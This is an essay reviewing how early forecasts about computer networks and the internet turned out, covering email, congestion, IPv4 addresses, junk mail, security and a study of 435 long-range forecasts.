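*The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) opened with the claim that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. Licklider, a psychologist at MIT, had earlier run ARPA's computing office, and Taylor was its director when the article appeared in April 1968, according to History of Information's *Licklider & Taylor Describe Features of the Future ARPANET*. Their evidence was a project meeting that Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, had held at the Stanford Research Institute. Each speaker's outline appeared on shared screens during the talk, and the speaker could call up reference files to show the details. In two days the participants did what might normally have taken a week. Licklider and Taylor thought the group could have done as well from thousands of miles apart,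 but the meeting could not test this because everyone was in the same room.

Their forecast about business trips rested partly on the same meeting, and partly on cost. They estimated that a computer link between Boston and Washington would cost $16 an hour. A day trip would cost $64 in fares, plus four hours of travel worth $16 each, for eight working hours in Washington:

(64 + 4 × 16) / 8 = $16 per hour.

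The designers expected the network link to get cheaper as the cost of processing halved every two years. A video call now costs almost nothing, but companies still send people to meetings. The Global Business Travel Association reported that spending on business travel passed its 2019 level in 2024, although it was still lower after adjusting for inflation. Cheap communication replaces some trips, but it may also create others, because it lets people work with distant customers and colleagues whom they later want to meet.

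Licklider and Taylor were right that there would be communities "not of common location, but of common interest". Programmers who have never met write software together, and people with rare diseases find one another. Licklider and Taylor also predicted that shared interests would matter more than proximity in deciding whom people interacted with most. The evidence for this is mixed. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 39% of heterosexual American couples who met in 2017 did so online. But Clark (2011) points out that people on Facebook usually link to friends they already know.

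"The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968) predicted that people would subscribe to services offering investment guidance, tax advice, news from their field, and announcements of cultural and sporting events. They would also consult dictionaries, encyclopedias, catalogues and teaching programs when they needed them. All of these services now exist, but many are free to the user.

Present evidence can't settle whether life online is "happier". In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to give up Facebook for four weeks and found that they became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations. This experiment measured cause and effect, but only for one website. In 2024 Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski reported, from surveys of 2.4 million people in 168 countries, that internet users were usually more satisfied with life than non-users. However, people who are already content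 or well off may be more likely to use the internet.

"The Computer as a Communication Device", a 1968 paper by J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, asked whether being online would be "a privilege or a right", and warned that the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity if only a favoured group had access. The warning was sound. By 2011 about 22% of American homes did not use the internet, while 80% of the 500 largest American companies accepted job applications only online. Clark reports that the non-users tended to be poorer, older and less educated. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of the world, were online in 2025. The share was 94% in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones.

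The article ends with a joke that unemployment would disappear forever if the network did for education what a few people hoped and if every mind responded, because the whole population would be caught up in an "infinite crescendo of on-line interactive debugging". Gizmodo's *How We Imagined the Internet Before the Internet Even Existed* reports this as a serious prediction, while Clark and colleagues suspect it was a wry comment on what working with computers is like. Even if the prediction was serious, it depended on those two conditions, and neither has been met.

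The article said that everyone who could afford a console would have the chance to find a calling. Clark and colleagues also credit it with anticipating that work would move to wherever people could do it best, and so perhaps with foreseeing offshoring. This seems too generous, because the article did not mention jobs moving abroad.

### Nobody planned for email

Roberts worked in Taylor's office but had a different idea of what the network was for. In a 1967 paper he listed five uses: balancing the load between computers, sending messages, sharing data, sharing programs, and running whole jobs on a distant machine. He wrote that messaging was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". This was a fair account of ARPA's reasons for funding the network. In *The ARPA Network* (1971), Roberts and Barry Wessler expected hardware sharing to be "probably the first activity"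 on it. Kahn, in *Resource Sharing Computer Communication Networks* (1972), still described the purpose as sharing databases, programs and hardware.

Roberts's remark proved wrong as a forecast within about five years. Email between machines on the ARPANET began in 1971, and according to a widely repeated figure, it made up three-quarters of the traffic in 1973. Roberts received so much of it that he wrote a program called RD to manage his inbox, according to Technics History's *The Computer as a Communication Device* (2019). In 1975 John Vittal's program MSG added a command that addressed replies automatically. EDP Analyzer (1977) described engineers, researchers and managers using email services many times a day.

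T. H. Myer and D. W. Dodds wrote in 1976 that messaging had "enormous potential for changing the way communication is done" throughout society, according to Living Internet. This was a good forecast, but they made it after watching email spread on the ARPANET for five years.

Licklider and Taylor thought that communication would matter more than shared hardware, but they did not foresee the role of email. Email is a kind of letter, and they wrote that "you will not send a letter or a telegram". They expected people to link their files and consoles instead, and work together on a shared model of a problem. Clark and colleagues note that advanced tools for working together were slow to prove their worth, while email dominated well into the 1990s. Video meetings and documents that several people edit at once are closer to what Licklider and Taylor described, but most office workers did not use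 them routinely until decades later.

### The telephone companies

Baran tried to interest AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, in packet switching. He recalled being told that "It's not going to work" and that the company would not compete with itself. The first objection was a forecast that proved wrong, while the second was a business reason for not wanting packet switching to succeed. Baran was recalling the reply more than thirty years later, so the wording may not be exact, but Roberts also remembered meeting "considerable anger and hostility" from communications professionals.

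The British Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, was more polite. *Donald Davies*, from History of Computer Communications, describes the replies to a proposal Davies circulated in December 1965. None were very enthusiastic, and some people objected that nobody could build the necessary switches. At least 120 people attended his lecture the following March, and a few of them, from the Post Office, became the core of the opposition to his plan.

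The objection about switches was reasonable at first. In August 1966 Davies's colleagues calculated that in a network with lines of 1.5 megabits per second, each switching computer would have to handle about 10,000 packets a second. Campbell-Kelly reports that this was impossible with any combination of hardware and software. Slower lines made the problem much easier, and the ARPANET began with lines of 50 kilobits per second, a thirtieth as fast. The Post Office eventually adopted packet switching.

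As late as 1994, some members of a US National Academies committee insisted that its report on the future of networking should not name the internet as that future. They expected the telecommunications industry to replace it with a commercial design. AT&T's researchers had helped develop one that suited voice calls better, but it was less successful than the internet. Clark and colleagues speculate that AT&T's early rejection of packet switching helped the technology, because a company that cared mainly about telephone calls might have narrowed the design. That is plausible, but David Clark was the internet's chief protocol architect in the 1980s, so he may be inclined to think that his group did better without AT&T.

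Cerf and Kahn's 1974 paper on joining dissimilar networks contains hardly any forecasts about society. Apart from an assumption about how many networks there would be, its main remark about the future was that networks with different owners would need some form of accounting. The internet's builders ignored this for about twenty years, until commercial operators took over and began to charge one another for carrying traffic.

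Louis Pouzin, who was building a network called Cyclades in France, thought much harder about the networks' owners. He was taking part in a dispute over two kinds of network design. In a datagram network, each packet travels independently and the computers at the edge reassemble the message. In a virtual-circuit network, the operator first sets up a connection and then keeps track of it, which gives the operator more control. Pouzin favoured datagrams and admitted he was biased. In 1976 he wrote that the technical choice might make little difference to the result, but that it signalled "a power struggle between carriers and computer industry".

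Pouzin expected the main fight to be between IBM, which dominated the computer business, and the telephone companies. He feared that governments would try to restrain IBM by letting their carriers monopolise data processing, and would destroy smaller firms instead. Carriers and computer makers did fight, backing rival standards through the 1970s and 1980s, but Abbate concludes in *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet* that no single company or technology could dominate the market. Pouzin's own network was among the losers. People often blame the hostility of the French telephone authority, on whose lines he depended, although Clark and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

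### How the forecasts widened

Clark and colleagues argue that people imagined broader possibilities when a new technology appeared. In 1945 Vannevar Bush imagined the Memex, a desk that would store a researcher's documents and the links between them, but a colleague who wanted to see them would have had to come and sit at the desk. Engelbart's 132-page report of 1962, on using computers to help people think, first discusses teamwork on page 105. Licklider's 1960 paper on people and computers solving problems together does not mention networks. Eight years later, when people were taking Baran and Davies's idea of packet switching seriously, he and Taylor wrote a whole article about networks. After IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, the internet's designers began to see that they might be connecting millions of machines rather than the thousands they had expected.

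Licklider doesn't fit this persuasive sequence perfectly. In 1963, two years before Davies's first draft, he sent colleagues a memo about linking their computers, addressed to the members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network". He seems to have needed several computers that people wanted to share more than he needed a new way of sending data.

The study also finds that the early writers were optimistic and mostly imagined scholarly uses. As late as 1988, a National Academies panel reviewing plans for a research network worried only that it might be too hard to use. *Network Requirements for Scientific Research* (Leiner, 1987) was concerned with access to supercomputers, data and collaborators. The study suggests that scientific collaboration was a good argument for funding, and that people seeking money had little reason to dwell on drawbacks. Clark admits that his own group passed up the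 chance to discuss what connecting personal computers to the internet might mean for society when it published a paper on the subject in 1985.

The focus on scholarly use was more typical of the American research network than of the whole field. It came from the agencies that paid for the network and the academics who used it. People outside that group could already imagine many other uses. Davies and Baran, for example, were writing about shoppers and gamblers before the ARPANET existed.

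### What the designers left out

The largest omission was advertising, which became the main source of income for the biggest online services. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about three-quarters of its revenue from advertising, and Facebook's owner, Meta, about 98%. The designers who considered payment assumed that users would pay for what they used. Davies proposed a price per packet, Licklider and Taylor expected distant computers to record each user's costs for billing, and Cerf and Kahn thought about accounting between networks. The idea of relying on advertising was already available, since it had funded commercial television since before any of these papers. The forecasts that Clark and colleagues collected mention advertising in 1992, when the magazine editor R. U. Sirius suggested that brain implants would play commercials 20% of the time.

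None of the designers foresaw that a few companies would dominate what people do online. Google now handles about nine in ten web searches. Pouzin worried about concentration, but he expected it among carriers and computer manufacturers.

Licklider and Taylor described something close to mass surveillance, though they intended it as a convenience. They imagined a program called OLIVER that would handle minor matters for its owner. At the owner's command, it would take notes on what he read, what he bought and where he bought it. It would also have a record of who his friends were. Advertising companies now keep similar records, but OLIVER was meant to work for its owner, who would decide who could see the files. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American intelligence agencies were also obtaining people's data from large internet companies.

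Baran was the main exception to the optimism. At a July 1966 congressional hearing on a proposed national data centre, he argued that separate computer files would amount to a central data bank once somebody linked them, even if nobody had planned one. In a 1967 essay, *The Future Computer Utility*, he warned that little more than trust protected the personal information people would store on shared computers, and that safeguards would be hard to add later. Licklider and Taylor wrote only that security and privacy were "beginning to get the attention they deserve".

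Political manipulation does not appear in any of the papers. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that posts by a Russian company might have reached 126 million Americans around the 2016 presidential election, although the figure does not measure the posts' effect on votes. Licklider and Taylor considered hostile governments only as opponents whom officials might understand better with a computer's help. They did not consider that those governments might use the network to address the public directly.

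## Security, abuse and growth on the working internet

The internet's designers also built assumptions about the future into the network when they chose, for example, how long a computer should wait for a reply or how many digits an address should have. Several of these assumptions failed, and in most cases somebody had already described the danger, often in Requests for Comments, the numbered notes that network engineers circulated among themselves.

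| Date | Assumption, forecast or warning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Break-ins are probably increasing | A worm disrupted thousands of computers in 1988 | Borne out |
| 1974 | 256 networks will be enough for the foreseeable future | Engineers had to change the scheme by 1981 | Not borne out |
| 1975 | Unwanted messages could overwhelm a computer that can't refuse them | Junk came to make up most email | Borne out |
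| 1977 | 32-bit addresses are enough for an experiment | They were | Borne out |
| 1977 | If the experiment works, a production version will follow | A replacement came in 1995 and spread slowly | Partly borne out |
| 1982 | A false routing message could cut off a network | One cut off YouTube in 2008 | Borne out |
| 1984 | Heavy traffic could make the network collapse | It did in October 1986 | Borne out |
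| 1990 | Medium-sized blocks of addresses will run out by March 1994 | Engineers changed the rules first | Cannot be scored |
| 1994 | Addresses will run out between 2005 and 2011 | The central pool ran out in February 2011 | Borne out |

### Congestion

A relay computer on the internet stores packets while they wait for a busy line, and discards new ones when its memory is full. The receiving computer acknowledges what it gets, and the sender resends anything not acknowledged in time. The original rules let the receiver limit how much data was on its way, so that a fast computer could not overwhelm a slow one, but they included no similar protection for the lines in between.

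Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, described how a sudden load could congest a network. Packets queue, so round trips take longer. If round-trip times rise faster than senders can adjust their timers, the senders treat delayed packets as lost and send them again. The duplicates lengthen the queues until relay computers run out of memory and discard packets, which the senders then repeat. Every packet ends up crossing the network several times, and little useful data gets through. Nagle called this "congestion collapse" and warned that the network would not recover by itself while the load lasted. Extra memory would make it worse, because the longer queues would hold even more duplicates.

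Nagle knew this because his group at Ford Aerospace had deliberately driven its own network into collapse. Ford's long-distance lines were slow and crowded, while the ARPANET had plenty of spare capacity and relay computers that held back anyone sending too much. He pointed out that the ARPANET had recently split in two and that other kinds of network were joining it, so its users could no longer rely on this protection.

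Part of his remedy concerned typing. Each character a person typed could travel in a packet of its own, with 40 bytes of overhead for one byte of data. Nagle made the sender hold back new characters until it received an acknowledgement for the earlier ones. On a line with a five-second round trip, 25 characters then needed two packets instead of 25, and the overhead fell from 4,000% to

(2 × 40) / 25 = 320%.

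He also had relay computers tell senders to slow down once about half their memory was full.

In October 1986 the collapse reached the wider internet. Jacobson and Karels (1988) report in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* that the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which were 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte file that had taken 25 seconds to send would have taken more than five and a half hours.

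They traced much of the trouble to the timers. Travel times grow roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − load), where the load is the share of the network's capacity in use. At 30% and 75% load this gives

1 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.4,

1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4.

Individual round-trip times also vary much more on a busy network. The specification suggested waiting about twice the average round trip before resending a packet. Jacobson and Karels calculated that this was adequate only up to 30% load. Above that, computers would resend packets that were merely late. Whoever chose the factor of two had in effect assumed that the network would stay mostly empty.

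Their repair made the timers allow for this variation and limited how many packets senders had in transit. A connection starts with one packet in transit and doubles the number with each round trip. If a packet goes missing, the sender treats this as a sign of congestion and starts again from one. Once it gets back to half its previous level, it adds only about one packet per round trip, because networks saturate easily and have trouble recovering. The two main rules took three lines of code each.

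Nagle foresaw the failure accurately but judged the repair less well. He thought controlling congestion by discarding packets was wasteful and might itself lead to collapse. Jacobson and Karels used discarded packets as their signal of congestion because every relay computer already produced it, and their method worked. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* says Jacobson is widely credited with allowing the internet to expand. ESnet has close ties to his old laboratory, but few engineers would disagree.

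### Four billion addresses

Cerf and Kahn's 1974 paper set aside 8 bits to identify a network, which allows 256 of them, and judged this sufficient for the foreseeable future. Cerf later explained the reasoning in a statement that NANOG's *IPv4 address length technical design* quotes. He and Kahn expected perhaps two national networks in each of 128 countries. Another 24 bits would identify the computers on each network, about 16.8 million of them, at a time when most computers were large, expensive machines that many people shared. The total was

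2⁸ × 2²⁴ = 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion addresses,

slightly more than the number of people alive in 1977.

Some engineers already wanted more. Cerf (2019), in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, recalled three camps in about 1977, which favoured 32 bits, 128 bits or addresses of variable length. Some people expected local networks to multiply and thought the extra space would be necessary. Variable addresses would have cost processing time, and long ones would have taken up room on slow lines. Every packet carries two addresses, so 128-bit addresses would have added

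2 × (128 − 32) = 192 bits, or 24 bytes.

This would have made a 41-byte packet carrying one typed character more than 50% longer, but a 1,000-byte packet only about 2% longer. The objection was therefore strong for typing and weak for sending files.

Cerf was running the programme at ARPA by then, and after a year of argument he chose 32 bits. He says in a transcript in DLTJ's *Vint Cerf on the Origins of 32-bit IP Addressing* that he wanted progress and that even the Defense Department didn't need 4.3 billion of anything. He expected to design a production version if the experiment succeeded, but Cerf (2009) wrote in *IPv4 address size debate*, "We sort of neglected that step." He was recalling these events at least thirty years later, but the 1974 paper confirms that he and Kahn had expected a small network.

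The forecast of 256 networks failed first. Universities and companies were installing their own local networks, and by 1981 engineers had divided the addresses into large, medium and small blocks to make room for them. In August 1990 engineers projected that the medium blocks, which suited most organisations, would run out by March 1994. They responded by allocating blocks in more flexible sizes, and the shortage did not come on that date, so the forecast was probably self-defeating.

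In 1994 engineers forecast that the whole supply of IPv4 addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011. The central pool was empty on 3 February 2011, but the regional registries still had some stock, and North America's lasted until September 2015. By 1994 people had been using the network for decades, so the engineers could extrapolate from records of its growth, an advantage that Cerf and Kahn had lacked.

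The replacement, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses, and engineers published its first specification in December 1995. By 2026, more than thirty years later, Google measured roughly half of its users connecting over IPv6. A computer with only a new address can't communicate directly with one that has only an old address, so early adopters had to support both and gained little. Engineers had also found a way for many devices in a home or office to share one old address, which made the shortage less urgent. This sharing lets an internet with 6 billion users keep using a system with 4.3 billion addresses. According to Computerworld, Cerf told journalists in 2016 that he would have liked 128 bits from the start if he could have justified it.

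### Junk mail

The first note on junk mail, *On the Junk Mail Problem* (Postel, 1975), was more about faulty computers than advertising. Postel observed that a computer on the ARPANET could not refuse messages, so it had to read everything that arrived. A faulty machine elsewhere could send so many messages that the receiving computer's own users would lose service. Postel proposed letting a computer tell the network to discard messages from any source that was misbehaving or "simply annoying".

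The first mass mailing came on 2 May 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation advertised its new computers to several hundred ARPANET users. An official notice called this a "flagrant violation", since the network was for government business, and promised action to prevent another. The engineer David Rosenthal, who includes the notice in *Nobody cared about security* (DSHR's Blog, 2018), thinks the response more or less solved the problem for sixteen years. It worked because the ARPANET's managers could identify anyone who misused the network and cut them off.

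That power disappeared as the network opened to business. In 1994 two lawyers advertised their immigration services across Usenet, a large system of discussion groups, and commercial junk email followed that December. *DON'T SPEW* (Hambridge and Lunde, 1999) called junk email "a monumental problem". Around 2009, security companies estimated that nearly nine in ten emails were junk, and the security firm Kaspersky put the share at 47% in 2024.

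Rosenthal argues that engineers responded quickly once the need was clear, since within months they had published or drafted ways for mail programs to check who was logging in. But such a check shows only that a sender has an account, and account holders can still send junk. Most of the relief came from filters and from shared lists of addresses from which servers refuse mail. The lists are close to what Postel had suggested, although he had in mind a few troublesome machines, not the thousands of hijacked home computers that junk mailers later used.

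David Clark treats junk mail as a drawback of letting anyone write to anyone. In *What Would a More Secure Future Look Like?*, he imagines a "Victorian" system in which strangers need an introduction before they can write. It would exclude most junk, but also a first letter from a customer or a distant cousin.

### Break-ins and the Morris worm

Warnings about hostile users are older than the ARPANET. In April 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, told a computing conference that when many people share a machine, one user's information may leak to another by accident or through a deliberate attack. He listed weak points in the hardware, the software, the communication lines and the staff. In 1970 a Defense Department panel under Ware concluded that existing technology could not secure a system open to users who had no security clearance and worked at unprotected terminals over unprotected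 lines. That description fits the later internet fairly well, but the report was secret until 1975.

Metcalfe (1973), who had helped to invent Ethernet that year, warned in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* that many people on the ARPANET used passwords such as their first names, their initials or the name of their computer spelled backwards. Dial-in machines let callers onto the network without identifying them, and people shared the telephone numbers freely. In the weeks before he wrote, someone had crashed at least two major computers in suspicious circumstances, and two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the controlling password of a third. Metcalfe suspected that dangerous break-ins were more common than anyone knew, and increasing.

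Fifteen years later, on 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It used known flaws in common Unix programs, including one for email, and it guessed passwords by trying people's names, forwards and backwards, and a list of several hundred words. It could infect the same machine repeatedly, until it was too slow to use. A common estimate, little better than a guess, is that the program reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. SC Magazine (2019) reports that Morris said he had only wanted to draw attention to security flaws. A court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

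System managers repaired the flaws, and the government paid for a new centre to coordinate the response to such emergencies. In about October 1989, the engineers who wrote the internet's standards appointed Steve Crocker to oversee security. He remembers suggesting that every standard should have a section on security. Brian Carpenter, who worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory, recalls that most of these sections were very weak for many years. Both accounts appear in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (Denny, 2026), which takes its title from the sentence that authors often used to complete the section with little effort.

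A story from MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, suggests why the earlier warnings had so little effect. Ricker, who tells it in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (2026), worked in one of MITRE's two computer security departments. The departments repeatedly asked colleagues to secure MITRE's dial-in modems, but nothing happened until one Monday, when the colleagues introduced a set of new protections without explanation. Ricker learned the reason much later, from a book by Clifford Stoll about German hackers who had been using MITRE's computers to reach others. Ricker gets the name of Stoll's laboratory wrong, so the details may not be exact. But the break-in had more influence on MITRE than the advice of its own staff, who included some of the country's leading experts on computer security.

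### Whether the founders foresaw hostile users

People often explain all this by saying that the founders never imagined users would attack one another, and some founders say much the same. According to Cloudmark's *"Father of the Internet" wasn't thinking about attacks*, Cerf recalled planning for many kinds of failure but not for attacks, because he assumed the Defense Department would encrypt every link. Alex McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET's relay computers, said in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* that he and his colleagues were mostly dealing with friendly people. They thought they were building a prototype and that somebody else would learn from their mistakes.

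Some of the people working on early networks did foresee security problems. Ware and Metcalfe both described hostile users in writing, and Metcalfe addressed his note to the people running the network. Dan Lynch, who managed computers at SRI International in California, remembers showing an army colonel in the late 1970s how easily anyone could forge an email. *Designs for an Internet* (Clark, 2017) quotes a 1982 note by Eric Rosen about the messages networks exchange to direct traffic. Rosen warned that a false message could keep traffic from arriving, and told programmers to "bear this in mind". This happened to YouTube in February 2008, when Pakistan Telecom tried to block the site within Pakistan and broadcast a false route to it. Much of the world lost access for about two hours.

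Clark makes a narrower and more convincing claim. He writes that he and his colleagues did think about security, but they pictured two people who trust each other and want to keep outsiders from reading or altering their messages. He says they missed that most communication would be between people who were willing to deal with each other but unsure whether they could trust each other. Someone opening an email from a stranger is in this position. Encryption doesn't help, because it protects a malicious message on its way to the victim just as well as a friendly one. Clark compares the malicious message to a letter full of anthrax, which the recipient would want somebody else to open first. He also told an audience at Google that almost everyone available to advise the designers on security came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which mainly wanted to keep secrets.

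The founders knew about vandals and snoops, but thought of the vandals as a few troublemakers whom managers could trace. David Walden, another of the relay engineers, assumed that anyone who misbehaved would lose their job. This was a reasonable forecast in 1973, when the network had 37 nodes, but it didn't suit a public network. Much of the reason the founders didn't foresee the network's criminals is that they didn't expect it to become public.

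Other founders say they saw the danger and accepted it to get the network working. Crocker told SC Magazine that there was "no question we traded speed-to-market for security". Cerf has said that if the designers had required encryption, the network might have been too difficult for people to adopt. Because these remarks make the founders look prudent instead of naive, they need support from other sources. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, an official at ARPA showed Ware's 1967 paper to Larry Roberts, who managed the ARPANET's design. Roberts's team asked the official not to impose a security requirement, because the system was already hard enough to build. Kaplan heard this decades later, but the account is specific and describes engineers who read a warning and decided to go ahead.

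In January 1972, computer scientists at a University of Colorado seminar discussed whether the network should identify the person behind each message. Peter Denning, who ran computers that strangers could try to log in to, wanted it to. He told Xconomy that most of those in the room opposed the idea because they believed people had a right to be anonymous. Denning believes identification would have prevented many later attacks. He may be too optimistic, because an attacker can work through somebody else's computer. Morris released his worm at MIT to hide that he was at Cornell, and a label identifying the MIT machine would have pointed investigators to the wrong university.

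Identification could be simple, however. When Peter Kirstein connected University College London to the ARPANET in 1973, he put a password on his gateway, partly to satisfy British and American officials. He later called it the first password on the ARPANET, presumably meaning the first for access to the network itself, since individual computers already had them. He claimed, in a passage quoted on Rosenthal's blog, that nobody breached security over his link in the fifteen years he ran it. Also in 1973, Metcalfe complained that American dial-in machines required no identification. The American sites could have done what Kirstein did, so they probably chose not to for convenience.

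Rosenthal calls the usual story a myth and offers a third explanation, American export controls. The law treated encryption software as a munition, so anyone who exported it needed a licence from the State Department. The ARPANET reached Norway and Britain in 1973, and Rosenthal argues that encryption would have confined it to the United States. In the mid-1980s, distributors of the Unix operating system removed encryption from the copies they sold abroad. The X Window System, developed at MIT, lets a program on one computer use the screen and keyboard of another. Jim Gettys wanted to protect what its users typed, but the university's lawyers advised that adding strong encryption would put the whole system under export control.

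Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. A grand jury investigated him for a possible export offence that carried three to five years in prison, and the government dropped the case only in 1996. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export encryption with 40-bit keys, which were too weak to be much use. Many developers left encryption out altogether, in Rosenthal's words "because they cared about staying out of jail".

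The evidence that the government interfered with the protocols themselves is weaker. Boing Boing (2002) quotes David Reed, who worked on the early internet, as saying that the NSA told ARPA it would take a very negative view of any security mechanism in them, but this is hearsay, which Reed qualified with "I am told". In Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, Cerf instead recalls working with the NSA from 1975 to design a secure internet, but says that the encryption equipment was secret and he could not use it publicly. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, was only a theory when researchers published it in 1976, and a practical method came too late for the 1978 standard.

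The historian Bradley Fidler has found that the Defense Department did build the secure network Cerf describes, as an encrypted system alongside the ARPANET that used the same technology. Design work began in 1973, and the system was operating by 1976, according to Xconomy. *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017) examines one of its devices, which the ARPANET contractor BBN developed in about 1973. The device sat between a computer and the network. It encrypted the contents of each packet but left the address readable, so ordinary relay computers could still deliver the packet.

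Fidler (2017), in *Cybersecurity governance*, concludes that the department separated network research from network security research and restricted the latter to military use. He therefore calls the early internet's lack of security "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise". His history is strong evidence that the department foresaw spying, since it funded protection against it. It is weaker evidence on whether the department foresaw attacks by the network's own users, because the encrypted system served people with security clearances.

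Export rules also explain less about those attacks than Rosenthal suggests. They explain well why outsiders could so easily read and forge internet traffic between about 1985 and 2000, when the network was spreading and developers had to choose what to ship. But encryption would not have stopped the Morris worm, which got in through faulty programs and bad passwords. Nor would it have stopped the "ILoveYou" virus of May 2000, which, SC Magazine reports, infected more than 45 million computers because people opened what looked like a love letter. Ricker's department at MITRE found that specialists had divided into rival camps, one trusting encryption and the other trusting secure operating systems. The department concluded that both were needed.

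Rosenthal writes that by 2000 an American company could sell one product with effective encryption worldwide. Banks and shops adopted encryption, but encrypted pages didn't reach half of those loaded by Firefox users until early 2017. This slow spread suggests that the law wasn't the main obstacle. For most of those seventeen years, website owners were able to encrypt their pages but decided that it wasn't worth the cost or trouble.

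The routing flaw that Rosen described lasted even longer. Engineers proposed that networks sign their routing messages with encryption keys so that nobody could forge them. Clark explains that a partial system offered little protection, because networks still had to accept unsigned messages from those that hadn't joined. Somebody also had to certify the keys, which would give them the power to disconnect a network. Several countries, including Russia, refused to accept a single authority with ties to the United States. Operators eventually adopted a version in which five regional registries certify who holds which addresses. By 2024, 42 years after Rosen's warning, it covered about half of the internet's routes.

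## How often long-range forecasts come true

Famous projects such as the bomb, recombinant DNA and the internet are a poor guide to what is normal, so several researchers have collected large numbers of old forecasts and checked each one. Most found that fewer than half came true. Others asked people to estimate the probabilities of future events and waited to see what happened, in one case for 25 years.

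### A check of 435 forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far he could trust forecasts of ten years or more. He commissioned a study from Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) began with 17 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen, including *The Limits to Growth*, United Nations population projections and two NASA reports. Mullins's team dropped one document because it only cited other people's forecasts, and extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16. They checked 435 of these. For most of the rest, they ran out of time or couldn't find good enough evidence.

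A forecast of a single date succeeded if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the time the forecaster had looked ahead. In 1964, for example, a panel of experts forecast that automatic translation would improve worldwide communication by 1984. They were looking 20 years ahead, so the margin was

20 × 0.3 = 6 years,

and the event had to happen between 1978 and 1990. Translation programs existed in 1984 but were of limited use. Mullins's team decided that a truly worldwide tool arrived only in 2009, when Google Translate could handle more than 40 languages. That was 25 years late, so the forecast failed.

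By this rule 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend by judgement | 37 | 41% |
| Computer and mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Population forecasts succeeded most often, at 41%. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and only 19% (17 of 91) for economic ones. Forecasts that looked further ahead seem to have done no worse, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones.

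At least 60 of the experts' 61 forecasts came from one report, which T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The panel's forecasts were bold and often vague. It expected astronauts to fly past Venus by 1984, and "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988. According to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, one panelist thought armies would learn to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. The panel also expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, which the world passed in 2022. The experts' low score of 16% therefore reflects one adventurous group, and another panel might have done much better.

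The comparison between the other methods has a similar weakness. All 37 of the trends extended by judgement came from one NASA report. The numerical trends came almost entirely from three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. With so few documents, nobody can tell whether a success rate reflects the method, the authors' skill or an easy subject.

Mullins concluded that every method beat a random guess. To work out what a guess would score, the team assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. The window for a 20-year forecast covers 13 years, so a guess would succeed with a probability of

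13 / 59 ≈ 0.22,

and the average over forecasts of all lengths is 21%. Most of the methods clearly beat that, but expert opinion did not. The test failed to show that the experts were worse than a guess, which is not evidence that they were better.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the finding about long horizons. The margin grows with the length of the forecast, so distant events are easier to hit by luck. The window is 7 years for a ten-year forecast and 19 years for a thirty-year one, which gives a guess a chance of

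7 / 59 ≈ 0.12,

19 / 59 ≈ 0.32.

Ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses would have. Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time, while guesses would have succeeded between 23% and 38% of the time, depending on the forecast's length. By this measure, accuracy was lower for longer-range forecasts. But the measure is crude, since it assumes every event is bound to happen within the 59 years, and Muehlhauser doesn't find it convincing either.

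### How the scoring affects the result

Muehlhauser also objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which produced some strange verdicts. In 1979 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast that Japan would produce 5 to 10% of the world's output in 2000. Japan's share that year was more than four percentage points above that range. Mullins counted the forecast as a success because the share fell into the range in 2006, just inside the permitted window.

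In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, forecast that senility would decline before 2000. Mullins's team found that it had declined by 1988, but the forecast counts as a failure because its window did not open until 1990. The RAND panel expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984. That forecast was given an error of 42 years because the bazooka appeared in 1942, although the panel can hardly have been predicting a weapon that already existed.

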